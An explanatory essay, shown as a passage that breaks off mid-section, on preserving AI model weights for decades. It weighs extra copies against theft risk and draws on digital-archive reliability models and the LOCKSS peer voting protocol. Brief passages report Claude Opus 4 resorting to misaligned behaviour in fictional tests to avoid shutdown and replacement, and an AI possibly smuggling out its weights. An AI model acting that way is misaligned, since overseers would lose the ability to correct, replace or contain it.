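# Many copies or few: integrity against security in archives of AI model weights

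## What is a weight archive, and why do integrity and secrecy conflict in it?

A weight archive keeps the weights of AI models unchanged for decades, usually long after the developers have stopped offering the models to the public. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the software to run them can run the model. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the leading companies keep their weights private and let customers reach the model only through an application or a programming interface, as Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. An archive of private weights has to preserve the right numbers until somebody needs them and keep everybody else from reading them in the meantime. Integrity and secrecy conflict because extra copies make the right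 numbers more likely to survive but also give a thief more places to steal them from.

### The size of a set, and the harm one bad block can do

The French company Mistral describes its flagship, Mistral Large 4, as a model with 1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, anyone has been able to download its weights from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, since October 29, 2026. Developers commonly store each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a trillion numbers take up 2 terabytes (TB). An older table in Mistral's *Model weights* fits this rule of thumb, giving 250 gigabytes as the minimum memory for running a model of 123 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for that open-weight model, which would fill 5.6 TB at 2 bytes each. A portable drive that fits in a coat pocket holds 2 TB, so a set of weights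 the size of Mistral Large 4's is easy both to archive and to steal.

Storage tends to fail in small pieces. Disks handle data in blocks, often of 4,096 bytes, so a 2 TB set of weights takes up about 488 million blocks, with 2,048 weights in each. The harm from one bad block depends on which bits have changed. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used for AI models, flipping the last bit changes a weight by less than 1%, which probably nobody would ever notice. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies a typical small weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a single number that large can dominate every calculation it enters.

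The damage can also go unnoticed. Mistral Large 4 has 128 specialised subnetworks, or "experts", and news.at reports that only four of them, plus one shared expert, work at any step. If the bad block is in an expert that few prompts use, the model could pass a casual test and fail months later. Nobody can correct a wrong weight from the weights around it, as a reader often can with a misprint in a book, and retraining the model would not, in practice, reproduce the same numbers. An archivist therefore needs some way to check every block.

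### Who has promised to keep weights

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made the clearest public promise to preserve weights in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. On November 4, 2025, it committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models that it deploys for significant internal use from then on. It promised to keep them for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

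Keeping a model available to the public means keeping machines ready to run it. Anthropic says the cost of this is roughly proportional to the number of models it offers, so it retires old ones. Storing a retired model's weights is cheap by comparison, and the company calls its promise to do so "a small and low-cost first step".

Anthropic gave four reasons for taking it. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with their successors. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 resorted to misaligned behaviour to avoid being shut down and replaced when it had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to do this if retirement is less final. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have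 morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. Storing the weights lets somebody run the model again for users or researchers, but a set with a few million wrong numbers may be no more useful for this than an empty drive.

The programmer Simon Willison said he was fully in favour of archiving weights, even though he called two of the four reasons for the promise "bizarre science fiction". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his comment in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*.

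Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024 and retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process under the new policy. It was an unusual first case because it remained available to some users. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains that retirement at Anthropic normally ends public access while the company keeps the weights internally, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced that paying subscribers could keep using the model and developers could request access. The later retirements are a more typical test of storage. According to the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, seven more Claude models had been retired by November 30, 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 was due to follow in January 2027.

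In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its models, Anthropic both loosened and extended the promise. It allowed an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, but also said it would try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. This addition partly answers Mowshowitz, who had objected that the original wording tied the models' fate to Anthropic's and had suggested a commitment to have others take over. But if Anthropic might fail suddenly, it would be prudent for a successor to hold a copy of the weights beforehand, and then there would be two buildings to guard, with two sets of staff.

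Other developers have said less about preserving old weights. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises customers at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, with shorter periods for specialised and preview versions. The promise doesn't cover what happens to the weights. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* also covers only access, announcing that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in February 2026 but stay available to outside developers. One user asked OpenAI to publish a clear policy on weights after retirement, in the forum post *Developer api/concern gpt-4*. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, a 2026 survey of what happens to retired models, Amanda Caswell named only Anthropic as publicly committed to preserving them. No other leading developer of private models appears to have made a comparable standing commitment by late 2026,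 though this is weak evidence that they discard old weights, since a company can keep them all without saying so.

No developer appears to have published how many copies it keeps. Anthropic gives neither a number nor a location in its commitment or in its list of retired models. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a list of locations would help a thief, but it leaves outsiders with no way to judge how durable the commitment is.

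Developers of open-weight models hardly need to promise to preserve the weights, because other people keep copies. Caswell points out that the files remain available on sites like Hugging Face whatever the original company does. But releasing the weights permanently gives up all secrecy. A developer cannot recall them, and Shivam notes that malicious actors can use and modify them like anybody else.

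The mathematician Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, objects to Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights, partly because they could be stolen. He grants that Anthropic's four reasons make a considerable case, but he rejects the safety one because he thinks people should never deploy an AI if they must adopt a policy to avoid provoking it. His main objection is that tests before release miss capabilities, and users have kept discovering new ones for months after a model's launch. A deployed model could therefore turn out to be extremely dangerous, for example because it is good at designing biological weapons, and its developer would have to shut it down fast. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might smuggle them out, so the developer ought to break its promise. Haggstrom finds this case plausible enough that he thinks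 Anthropic should not have made the promise.

That last step seems too strong, because a promise can carry an exception. Anthropic's constitution now has one, but the only example it gives is a legal duty to delete, and a company might hesitate to apply the exception to a danger that no court or regulator has ruled on. As a compromise, a commenter on Haggstrom's essay proposed keeping the dangerous weights offline in a sealed facility, letting researchers study them for a while, and deleting them on a fixed date.

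### The conflict in numbers

A custodian is a person or organisation that holds something for the archive. In the simplest arrangement, each custodian holds a full copy, which is a complete and readable set of the weights in one place. The weights have integrity if they are still exactly what the developer deposited, and secrecy if nobody unauthorised can read them. Loss means that nobody can recover a correct set. Theft means that an unauthorised party has obtained enough to read the complete weights. Theft can leave every copy in the archive intact, because a thief can copy a file without removing or changing it.

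Two tools, hashes and encryption, recur throughout the subject. A hash is a short digest that a program computes from a file, and any accidental change to the file will almost certainly change the digest. Mistral has published a 32-character hash beside the raw weights of its early model Mistral-7B-v0.1, and anyone who computes the same hash from a download can be fairly sure that the weights were not corrupted on the way. Encryption turns the weights into ciphertext, which nobody can read without a short secret called a key, unless the cipher is broken. Encryption keeps the weights secret, which hashes do not, but it also adds a new way to lose them, because an archive that loses the only key has lost the weights too.

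Suppose an archive holds a 2 TB set of weights. Over the archive's life, each custodian who receives a full copy has a 5% chance of losing it and a 5% chance of having it stolen. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose also that what happens to one custodian is independent of what happens to the others.

An archive keeps *n* copies of the weights, each with a different custodian. Each custodian has a probability *p* of losing its copy and a probability *q* of having it stolen, independently of the others. The archive loses the weights only if every custodian loses its copy, which has probability *pⁿ*, so adding copies makes loss less likely. But adding copies makes theft more likely, because a thief needs only one. All *n* copies escape theft with probability (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*, so the probability that at least one is stolen is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. If *q* is 5%, the probability with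 three copies is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%.

| Full copies | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) | 14.3% |
| 5 | about 0.00003% (1 in 3.2 million) | 22.6% |

Going from one copy to three removes nearly all of the risk of loss and raises the risk of theft by about 9 percentage points. Going from three to five cuts the risk of loss another 400-fold, but that risk was already only an eightieth of a percentage point, and the risk of theft rises by about 8 more points. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how much worse a theft would be than a loss, which the formulas don't determine.

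They do cover deletion, though. With *n* = 0, loss is certain and theft is impossible, a trade Haggstrom would make for a sufficiently dangerous model.

The low figures for loss assume, among other things, that somebody can tell a sound copy from a damaged one, which they can do by checking it against a reference hash computed at deposit. The formula also ignores repair, so an archive that replaces lost copies from surviving ones would have a lower chance of loss than *pⁿ*.

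The independence of the custodians matters most. If they all run the same faulty software, or trust the same dishonest administrator, their copies will tend to be lost or stolen together. In the extreme case, where whatever happens to one copy happens to all, any number of copies behaves like a single one and both risks return to 5%. Even slight dependence can greatly raise the risk of loss. A 0.1% chance of one event that destroys all three copies is already eight times the 0.0125% in the table. Dependence lowers the risk of theft, however, because break-ins that happen together leave more occasions with no break-in at all. Making the custodians more independent, without making any of them harder to rob, therefore brings the archive closer to both the tiny chance of loss and the large chance of theft in the table.

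## Why do digital archives keep many independent copies?

An archive that repairs damaged copies from sound ones loses the data only if the remaining copies fail before it finds and repairs the damage. Its safety therefore depends on how many copies it keeps, how independently they fail, and how quickly it finds faults.

### Faults, detection and repair

Baker, Shah and colleagues model two kinds of fault in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (2006). A visible fault, such as a disk crash, is noticed at once. A latent fault, such as a silently changed block or a folder that an administrator deleted by mistake, stays hidden until somebody looks for it. Archives look for latent faults through audits, which check that a stored holding is present and unaltered.

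The model starts with mirrored data, meaning two copies. After a fault in one copy, the archive depends on the other until it has made a repair. Baker and colleagues call this interval the window of vulnerability. After a visible fault, the window lasts as long as the repair. After a latent fault, it also includes the time before anybody detects the fault. If the window is short, the chance of a second fault within it is roughly its length divided by the mean time to a fault. Multiplying the rate of first faults by the chance of a second one, adding up the combinations of visible and latent faults, and inverting the total gives the mean time to data loss:

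MTTDL = α · ML² · MV² / [(MV + ML) · (MRV · ML + (MRL + MDL) · MV)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's disk example |
|---|---|---|
| MV | mean time to a visible fault | 1.4 million hours |
| ML | mean time to a latent fault | 280,000 hours |
| MRV | mean time to repair a visible fault | 20 minutes |
| MRL | mean time to repair a latent fault | 20 minutes |
| MDL | mean time to detect a latent fault | 1,460 hours with three audits a year |
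| α | correlation factor | 1 if faults are independent, 0.1 if correlated |

An α of 0.1 means that once one copy has failed, the other tends to fail ten times sooner than it otherwise would. The example uses a pair of 146 GB Seagate disks. The paper's assumption that latent faults are five times as common as visible ones comes from earlier research.

| Arrangement | Mean time to data loss | Chance of loss in 50 years |
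|---|---|---|
| No audits | 32.0 years | 79.0% |
| Three audits a year, independent faults | 6,128.7 years | 0.8% |
| Three audits a year, α = 0.1 | 612.9 years | 7.8% |

Without audits, a latent fault can go undetected for decades, so Baker and colleagues assume that a second fault will almost certainly occur before anybody repairs the first. The resulting mean time to data loss, 32 years, is the same as the mean time to a latent fault on one disk, so the second disk adds no protection. With three audits a year, a latent fault stays hidden for 1,460 hours on average, half the time between audits, and the mean time to data loss grows about 190-fold. Correlation between faults then reduces that mean time by nine-tenths.

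The absolute numbers are rough. The paper gets 6,128.7 years from a shortcut that ignores visible faults, while the full formula gives about 5,100. The formula also counts first faults in only one of the two copies, so the true figure would be about half of that. On the other hand, the example treats a latent fault on each disk as fatal, even though an archive could repair bad blocks in different places by copying the good version of each from the other disk.

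Greenan, Plank and Wylie object to the measure itself in *Mean time to meaningless*. Models of this kind usually assume that an old disk is no more likely to fail than a new one. A mean of many centuries also reveals little about the first ten years. Rosenthal gives an example in *Keeping Bits Safe* (2010). If three of ten storage systems lost data in their first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million, the mean would be 2.4 million years, but nobody would trust a system with a 30% chance of failing in its first year. Greenan and colleagues allow that the measure may be useful for quick relative comparisons, and the disk example is best read as one.

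Baker and colleagues conclude that the most important strategies are to detect latent faults quickly, repair them quickly and automatically, and make the copies more independent. Better disks would also help, since the mean time to data loss grows with the square of the time between faults, but they are expensive. At 2005 prices, an enterprise disk cost about 14 times as much per byte as a consumer disk. It reduced the chance of a visible fault in five years from 7% to 3%, and the expected number of unrecoverable bit errors only from eight to six.

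More frequent audits are cheaper. In the disk example, detection takes up nearly all of the time between a latent fault and its repair, so going from three audits a year to twelve would roughly quadruple the mean time to data loss. Audits matter even if latent faults are rare. If these faults are ten times rarer than visible ones but go undetected, the paper's estimate of the chance of data loss in 50 years is still 26.8%, with α at 0.1.

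Fast repair hardly matters in this example because copying a disk takes minutes. It matters much more when a whole custodian fails and the archive has to find a replacement. Automatic repair also avoids human mistakes, though Baker and colleagues warn that faulty or compromised repair software can itself damage data.

### How a common cause limits the gain

The third strategy, independence, becomes more important as the number of copies grows. For *r* copies, and with simplifying assumptions, Baker and colleagues estimate the mean time to data loss as

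MTTDL = MV · (α · MV / MRV)ʳ⁻¹

With the disk's figures, each extra copy multiplies the mean time by 4.2 million if faults are independent, but by only 10 at the lowest α the paper considers reasonable, about two in a million.

Even this overstates the benefit of extra copies if one event can destroy all of them. A common cause is an event or flaw that damages or exposes several holdings at once. Suppose an event that destroys every copy has a chance *c* of happening over the life of the archive, and each custodian otherwise has an independent chance *p* of losing its copy. With *n* copies, the chance of losing them all is *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*, which cannot fall below *c*. The table uses the illustrative 5% risks of loss and theft from the running example and adds an illustrative 1% chance of a common cause.

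| Full copies | Loss without a common cause | Loss with a 1% common cause | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% | 14.3% |
| 5 | about 0.00003% | 1.00% | 22.6% |

An archive with three copies would do far better to halve the risk of losing them all to a common cause than to add two more copies. Halving that risk would lower the overall risk of loss to about 0.51%, a reduction roughly 40 times as large as the extra copies would bring, and would not raise the risk of theft.

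The events that make several machines fail together are often ordinary. Baker and colleagues cite a six-month study of 368 disks at the University of California, Berkeley, in which a single power cut accounted for 22% of all machine restarts. People cause many of the worst losses. Rosenthal (2010), in *Bit Preservation*, repeats a report that operator error caused three-quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years. An administrator with access to every copy can make the same mistake on all of them. The British Library therefore designed its archive so that no single administrator could affect more than one copy.

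It also helps to keep copies far enough apart that one disaster doesn't disrupt them all. The attacks of September 11, 2001 destroyed a New York data centre, and its work passed correctly to a backup centre across the river. But staff couldn't get through the chaos in the streets to the backup, and eventually it could no longer run unattended.

Better measurements of correlated failure came later. *Correlated Failures* (Rosenthal, 2021) describes a study in which Shujie Han and colleagues examined nearly one million solid-state drives in Alibaba's data centres. Drives in the same machine or rack often failed together, sometimes within a minute. The researchers then simulated different ways of storing data and found that three copies lost nothing if drives failed independently. With the failures that had actually occurred, the chance of data loss was 10.1% with three copies and 59.9% with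 two. A calculation that assumes independence can therefore badly underestimate the risk. These figures are the chance that a whole data centre loses some of its data, so the chance for any one file is far smaller. Failures should also be less correlated between custodians in different cities than between drives in one building.

### Does the difficulty of scale apply to a few terabytes?

Rosenthal, one of Baker's co-authors, reduces what archivists know about keeping data safe to three rules in *Keeping Bits Safe*. Data are safer when there are more copies, when the copies are more independent of each other, and when archivists audit them more often.

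He adds that each rule gets harder to follow as the amount of data grows. Every copy costs more, so an archive can afford fewer. Fewer storage technologies remain affordable, so more of the copies end up on the same one. Each audit takes longer and costs more, so the archive audits less often.

His test case is a petabyte (1,000 TB) that must have a 50% chance of surviving a century without a wrong bit. If bits flipped at random, as radioactive atoms decay, each bit would need a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. No affordable experiment could show that a storage system is that reliable.

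A 2 TB set of weights is 500 times smaller than a petabyte archive, but its bits would still need a half-life of 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. The set would pick up about 2,400 wrong bytes in six months at the rate of lasting corruption that the physics laboratory CERN measured in its own storage in 2007. An archive of weights therefore needs several copies and regular audits, just as a petabyte archive does.

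Model weights are much cheaper to copy and store than a petabyte-scale archive because they are smaller. Rosenthal quotes a 2008 cost of about $1.05 million a year for one online copy of a petabyte, which comes to $2,100 a year for a 2 TB set of weights. Custom hardware could check a petabyte in a month over three fast network connections, and at that speed 2 TB would take about an hour and a half. A 2 TB set also fits on disk, flash or tape at a modest price, so an archive could easily keep copies on different media. Fifty sets would take up only a tenth of a petabyte.

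Money and time hardly limit how many copies an owner can keep of a few terabytes of weights, but custodians the owner can trust with them are scarce. This scarcity may also make it harder to keep the copies independent than it is for a library. If only a few organisations can meet a strict security standard, they may well buy the same equipment, hire the same contractors and answer to the same government.

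### Where the advice to keep three copies comes from

Many archivists aim for three copies. Under a widely used 2013 guide from the National Digital Stewardship Alliance, an American group of preservation institutions, archives should keep two copies at the lowest level and three at every higher level. The Keepers Registry, which tracks who preserves academic journals, counted 20,127 titles kept by at least three preservation services in 2022.

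Rosenthal (2022), in *Where Did The Number 3 Come From?*, found no strong theoretical reason for keeping three copies. The best-known theorem in the area gives a higher number. A system needs 3*f* + 1 members to survive *f* simultaneous failures, even when the failed members behave in the worst possible way, so it needs four copies for one failure and seven for two.

Rosenthal gives two reasons why archives don't follow the theorem. The theorem guarantees perfect behaviour up to *f* failures and nothing beyond that, whereas an archivist wants to know how likely *f* + 1 failures are. Seven copies also cost more than twice as much as three, so an archive with a fixed budget would have to spend less than half as much on each, and the cheaper copies would fail more often.

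In a comment, a reader named Greg Janée offered a practical argument for keeping three copies. If an archive has only two and loses one, it has no backup while it rebuilds the lost copy. A third copy provides that backup. This seems to be the best reason for keeping three, although it assumes that nothing will destroy two copies at once. Another commenter described the registry's threshold as a simple indicator of safekeeping, chosen partly because it appeals to common sense.

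The registry also counts services rather than copies, and each service presumably keeps several copies. Three services may therefore hold nine or more copies, which suits a journal better than private weights. Rosenthal points out that the services might all rent storage from the same cloud provider. The archive would then have more than three copies to guard and less independence than three services with separate storage would provide.

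In the same article Rosenthal ranks extra copies first, then independence, and faster detection and repair last. Baker and colleagues put detection, repair and independence at the top. The rankings are easier to reconcile if each extra copy helps less than the one before, as Rosenthal says it does. An archive with one copy most needs a second, but once it has five, better audits would probably help more than another copy.

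### Simulating copies and audits

Altman and Landau (2020), in *Selecting Efficient and Reliable Preservation Strategies*, extended Baker's approach with hundreds of thousands of simulations. Their simulated library held 10,000 documents, and each copy of the collection was on a server run by a different institution.

Damage could occur at four levels. A bad disk sector destroyed one copy of a document. A "glitch", such as an air conditioning failure, temporarily raised the rate of bad sectors. An institution could fail, and its whole copy would be lost. A major shock, such as a recession or a war, could shorten the lives of many servers or remove as many as three at once. The library used audits to find the damage and repaired it from sound copies.

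Without auditing, no reasonable number of copies prevented significant losses over long periods. Three copies audited annually did better than five that were never audited. Five copies audited annually suffered little or no loss over a century, for any plausible disk quality.

Once institutions could fail, that schedule was no longer enough. To last 30 to 100 years with five copies and annual audits, the library needed servers with half-lives of at least eight to ten years. Altman and Landau cite research suggesting that firms have a half-life of no more than a decade. Splitting the annual audit into four quarterly parts greatly improved survival, because the library then contacted every server each quarter and could replace dead ones sooner.

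| Type of shock | What proved insufficient | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers fail at once | five or seven copies with quarterly audits | weekly audits, perhaps with slightly more copies |
| Three servers fail at once | up to nine copies with monthly audits | eight copies with weekly audits, which "may suffice" |

These results apply to severe and frequent shocks over ten years. For ordinary use, Altman and Landau recommend five to seven copies in a 2019 preprint, with an annual audit divided into weekly parts. They identify vulnerabilities shared by several services as the most critical source of risk, which agrees with the arithmetic of common-cause failures.

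The parts of the audit must not overlap. Some archives check a random tenth of their holdings every month, which leaves each block a 0.9¹² chance, or about 28%, of being missed by all twelve checks in a year. In a 2 TB set, that would leave some 138 million blocks unchecked. Checking the blocks in order takes about the same amount of work and covers all of them.

The results for disk sectors don't transfer neatly to weights. In the simulation, a library that loses one document still has 9,999 others, whereas an archive of weights needs every block of a single huge object. The results for institutions transfer better, because a custodian that goes bankrupt loses everything it holds, whether documents or weights. All these results depend on assumed failure rates. Altman and Landau report finding little direct evidence on how fast disk sectors decay, so they tested a wide range of rates.

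A post from the Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for archives and libraries, questioned how much the findings would help organisations with little money. Extra copies cost money and extra audits take staff time, so the writer saw little reason to prefer one over the other. For private weights, however, the two differ in security risk. An extra full copy gives a thief another target for as long as the archive lasts, while an extra audit adds only the risk of reading an existing copy. That risk isn't zero, especially if somebody must connect an offline copy to a machine for the audit. But an archive that worries about theft should generally get what it can from auditing before it adds a custodian.

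### When somebody wants the data destroyed

An owner or a government that wants data gone may seek out every copy, whereas disk failures are not deliberate. Rosenthal argues that the number of copies needed depends on what threatens them. He helped develop LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), in which libraries hold copies of the same material and compare them by voting. He estimates that LOCKSS needs at least about seven copies, but he bases this on experience rather than data and warns against applying it to other systems.

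The most damaging threats, such as operator error and insider attacks, are the hardest to model. They tend to affect several copies together, and data on them are scarce because embarrassed victims often cover them up. Rosenthal therefore expects calculations to underestimate how many copies an archive needs.

His main example is government documents. The United States government used to distribute these on paper to many libraries, and to recall a document it had to notify all of the librarians. Some of them would feel a duty to publicise the request or hide a copy. If only a few specialised archives held the documents, a government could pressure each of them and would easily work out who had leaked the request. Protection against suppression therefore requires many more copies than protection against failing disks.

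Weights could face a similar threat. A developer might want to destroy a model that had become evidence in a lawsuit, or a new owner might not keep its predecessor's promises. A state might order the deletion of a model it found politically inconvenient. If the developer holds all the copies, one decision can delete them all, however many there are. An additional custodian protects against this only if it can refuse, in law and in practice, to delete its copy.

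Rosenthal's librarians protect a document by making the request to delete it public and by hiding copies. Making the request public works just as well for weights, since a custodian can announce that it has received a deletion order without revealing the weights. Hiding a copy preserves a public document, but a custodian who hides private weights from their owner has committed the theft that the archive was supposed to prevent.

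Relying on many custodians also makes the weights much harder to keep secret. Suppose, again for illustration, that each custodian independently has an 80% chance of obeying an order to destroy its copy. The chance that all obey is 51% with three custodians, 21% with seven, and about 1% with 20. But if each also has a 5% chance of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 30% with seven custodians and 64% with 20. Custodians in a single country would probably obey or refuse together, so the protection would be weaker than this. Spreading them over several countries would help, but it would also put the weights within reach of several governments, any of which might seize them.

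Deleting a model may also be the right decision, which is seldom true of government records. The developer of Haggstrom's dangerous model ought to be able to destroy it, but an archive built to defy its owner and every government would keep it. The case for having many custodians of private weights therefore seems weak. A few independent custodians could instead be required to publish any deletion order and, unless the danger is urgent, to wait a fixed time before obeying it. This would keep much of the benefit of publicity with far fewer full copies to steal.

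## How does LOCKSS make copies check one another?

In a LOCKSS network, each library's machine regularly compares its copy of a journal with the copies on a random sample of other machines. If nearly all of them differ from its own, the machine replaces its copy. Nobody keeps a master copy. About 50 libraries began testing an early version in 1999, but it could not grow to the size its designers wanted, and their first redesign was too easy to attack. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting* (Maniatis, Roussopoulos and colleagues, 2003) proposed the design that later versions build on. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* (Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues, 2005) strengthened it, when about 80 libraries were using the system. LOCKSS has since completely rewritten the software but kept the same audit and repair protocol, so old and new machines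 can work in one network.

### A poll, step by step

Each participating machine in LOCKSS is a peer, with its own full copy of a document and a "reference list" of other peers it has recently dealt with. A poll runs as follows.

1. The peer that calls the poll picks 20 peers at random from its reference list and invites them to vote.
2. The caller and the voters generate fresh random numbers for this poll.
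3. Each voter computes a hash of the random numbers together with its whole copy, and sends the result to the caller as its vote.
4. The caller computes the same hashes from its own copy and counts how many votes match.
5. The caller keeps its copy, repairs it or raises an alarm, depending on the count.

The random numbers change every hash in every poll, so a voter cannot reuse an old hash after its copy has decayed. The voter and the caller must each reread their whole copy for every poll.

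A poll needs a quorum of ten votes. If fewer arrive, the caller tries again soon. In the 2003 simulations, a clear result could include at most three dissenting votes.

| Result | With 20 votes | With 10 votes |
|---|---|---|
| The caller keeps its copy | 17 to 20 match | 7 to 10 match |
| The caller repairs its copy | 0 to 3 match | 0 to 3 match |
| The caller raises an alarm | 4 to 16 match | 4 to 6 match |

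To repair its copy, the caller fetches a new one from a randomly chosen voter that disagreed with it and recounts the votes. If the new copy doesn't match the vote of the peer that supplied it, the caller discards both the copy and the vote. After an alarm, a librarian has to contact the other libraries, compare the copies and find out why they differ.

The alarm works because accidents and attacks produce different votes. Random damage almost never changes two copies in the same way, so nearly all the other copies agree with a sound copy and disagree with a damaged one. A close vote means that many copies contain the same wrong data, which rarely happens by chance. An attacker who wants readers to see a false version has to put the same wrong data in many copies, and risks an alarm in every poll where he lacks an overwhelming majority.

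In Giuli and colleagues' revised version, a peer typically polls every three months and treats 80% of the votes as a landslide. It compares copies one block at a time, so it can repair a single bad block without fetching the whole copy. It also contacts voters individually over the three months. In the earlier version, a peer calling a poll needed many voters to be free at the same moment, so an attacker could stop polls just by keeping voters slightly busier.

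### Slowing an attacker down

The most dangerous attacker in this setting runs peers that vote honestly for years, get onto other peers' reference lists, and start voting falsely only when they can win. LOCKSS makes this harder by controlling how peers get onto the lists.

Only votes from the "inner circle" count toward the result. Each inner-circle voter also nominates peers from its own list, and the caller invites some of these nominees to vote as an "outer circle". The caller uses the outer circle's votes to test newcomers, and adds those that vote with the consensus to its list. It then removes from the list the inner-circle peers whose votes decided the poll, so it will consult different ones next time. It also adds a few peers from a list of colleagues that its own librarian chose, so that an attacker's nominees can never fill the whole list.

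LOCKSS deliberately makes callers and voters prove that they have done a set amount of otherwise useless computation before anyone does useful work for them. How long this takes depends on the speed of a computer's memory, which varies less between machines than processor speed does. Inviting one voter takes the caller more than six times as much work as hashing the document once, so nobody can swamp the network with invitations without doing a lot of computation.

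The more important limit is on how often polls happen. An attacker can use the protocol to spoil a peer's copy only by winning a poll that the peer itself has called. Each peer calls polls at a slow, fixed rate, and even an attacker with a million computers can't make it call them more often. Peers don't change their rate when polls fail, because an attacker could exploit that. As a result, a peer may need several poll intervals to recover from a catastrophic storage failure, as Giuli and colleagues acknowledge.

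The designers also avoided long-term secrets. A key that must stay secret for decades is likely to leak, and an archive cannot safely copy and audit a key as it can a journal. Peers therefore need to keep a secret only for the length of one poll. For the same reason, the designers didn't want to depend on publishers' digital signatures, or on encryption, which would turn the problem of preserving a document into one of preserving its key. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* rejects a central store of reference hashes as an "alarmingly central point of failure or attack".

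### What the simulations found

Maniatis and colleagues simulated 1,000 peers, each with one document that took 120 seconds to hash. They gave the attacker unlimited computing power and any number of false identities. Unlike any real attacker, he could use an "oracle" to learn which polls he could safely attack. A software flaw let him take over some of the peers at the start. He then spent up to 20 years getting these peers onto honest peers' lists before attacking for up to 10 years.

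When the attacker began with control of 30% of the peers, a reader who visited a random peer already had a 30% chance of seeing a bad copy. In the worst case, about two years of sustained attack raised that chance to 34%. The extra four points came from corrupting about 6% of the copies on the other 70% of peers.

Random sampling explains much of this. If 30% of the peers on a caller's list belong to the attacker and all 20 invited peers vote, he needs at least 17 of them to replace the caller's copy without an alarm, and the chance of drawing that many is roughly one in two million. If only ten vote, he needs at least seven, and his chance rises to about 1%. A patient attacker can increase his share of the list over time. Once he controls half of it, his chances are about 0.1% with 20 votes and 17% with ten.

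In these simulations, no attack both went undetected for ten years and did serious damage. About a fifth of the attacks had raised no alarm after ten years, but they had damaged only about 5% of the honest copies. The most destructive attacks damaged about 20%, and peers detected them much sooner.

False alarms were rare. Assuming each copy suffered random, unnoticed damage every five years on average, a false alarm occurred somewhere in the network every 44 days in the worst case, or about once every 120 years for any one peer. The assumed damage rate was probably pessimistic, since more than 200 machine-years of testing at real libraries had turned up only one peer with noticeable errors of this kind.

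Simulations of the 2003 design showed that an attacker with about 50 machines could invite peers to so many useless polls that the whole network of 1,000 peers stopped auditing. Peers would raise an alarm after about nine months, which the designers thought was soon enough to prevent lasting damage. In the 2005 version, a peer limits how many invitations it considers from strangers and from peers that have asked for more votes than they have given. In simulations of that version, flooding peers with requests, even with unlimited computing power, did less harm than blocking their internet connections. To affect the archive significantly, an attacker would have to cut off most of the peers for months.

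These results are impressive, but they come from simulations. Although the oracle makes them pessimistic, Maniatis and colleagues had not proved that their attacker used the best strategy, so a cleverer one might do more damage. Their model also assumes that peers run several independent versions of the software, and real networks have been less varied. Version 1 of LOCKSS ran only on Linux systems compatible with Red Hat's, and a flaw in software that all the peers share could give an attacker control of far more than 30% of them. Version 2 runs on a wider range of Linux systems, which should help.

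### CLOCKSS, a closed network of twelve

Most private weights would need a less open arrangement than a network that any library can join. CLOCKSS, a non-profit "dark archive" of scholarly publications, uses LOCKSS software in a closed network. It gives users no access to its contents unless a "trigger" event occurs.

CLOCKSS's *Preserving Scholarship for Future Generations* lists 12 mirror sites, 65 million journal articles and 586,900 books. The hosts listed in CLOCKSS's *Archive Nodes* are in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, and Stanford University runs two of the 12 machines. New material that CLOCKSS collects from publishers' websites counts as preserved only after every production machine has taken it in and at least one poll on it has succeeded.

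According to CLOCKSS protocol documentation from around 2014, each machine calls a poll on each of its holdings about once every 100 days. With 12 machines, one of them therefore calls a poll on any given holding about every eight days. Over 59 days of monitoring, staff recorded more than 40,000 completed polls, and the overwhelming majority showed complete agreement. The others probably involved machines that were still collecting the content. This is good evidence that routine polling works for real collections, but it doesn't test the archive against a serious attacker.

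CLOCKSS is a closed network whose 12 machines identify each other with digital certificates. An attacker therefore cannot join under many false names, so CLOCKSS leaves out the protocol's defences against this. It relies instead on certificate keys, which have to stay secret for longer than one poll. That seems a sensible trade-off, because the network can issue a new key if a machine loses its old one.

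Even when a network admits only known members, some may be untrustworthy, because an intruder who takes over a legitimate machine also gets its certificate and its vote.

### What voting would expose

If the custodians of a private model ran such a network, the votes themselves would reveal almost nothing. A hash of a few dozen characters cannot contain 2 TB of weights, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from a good hash of it.

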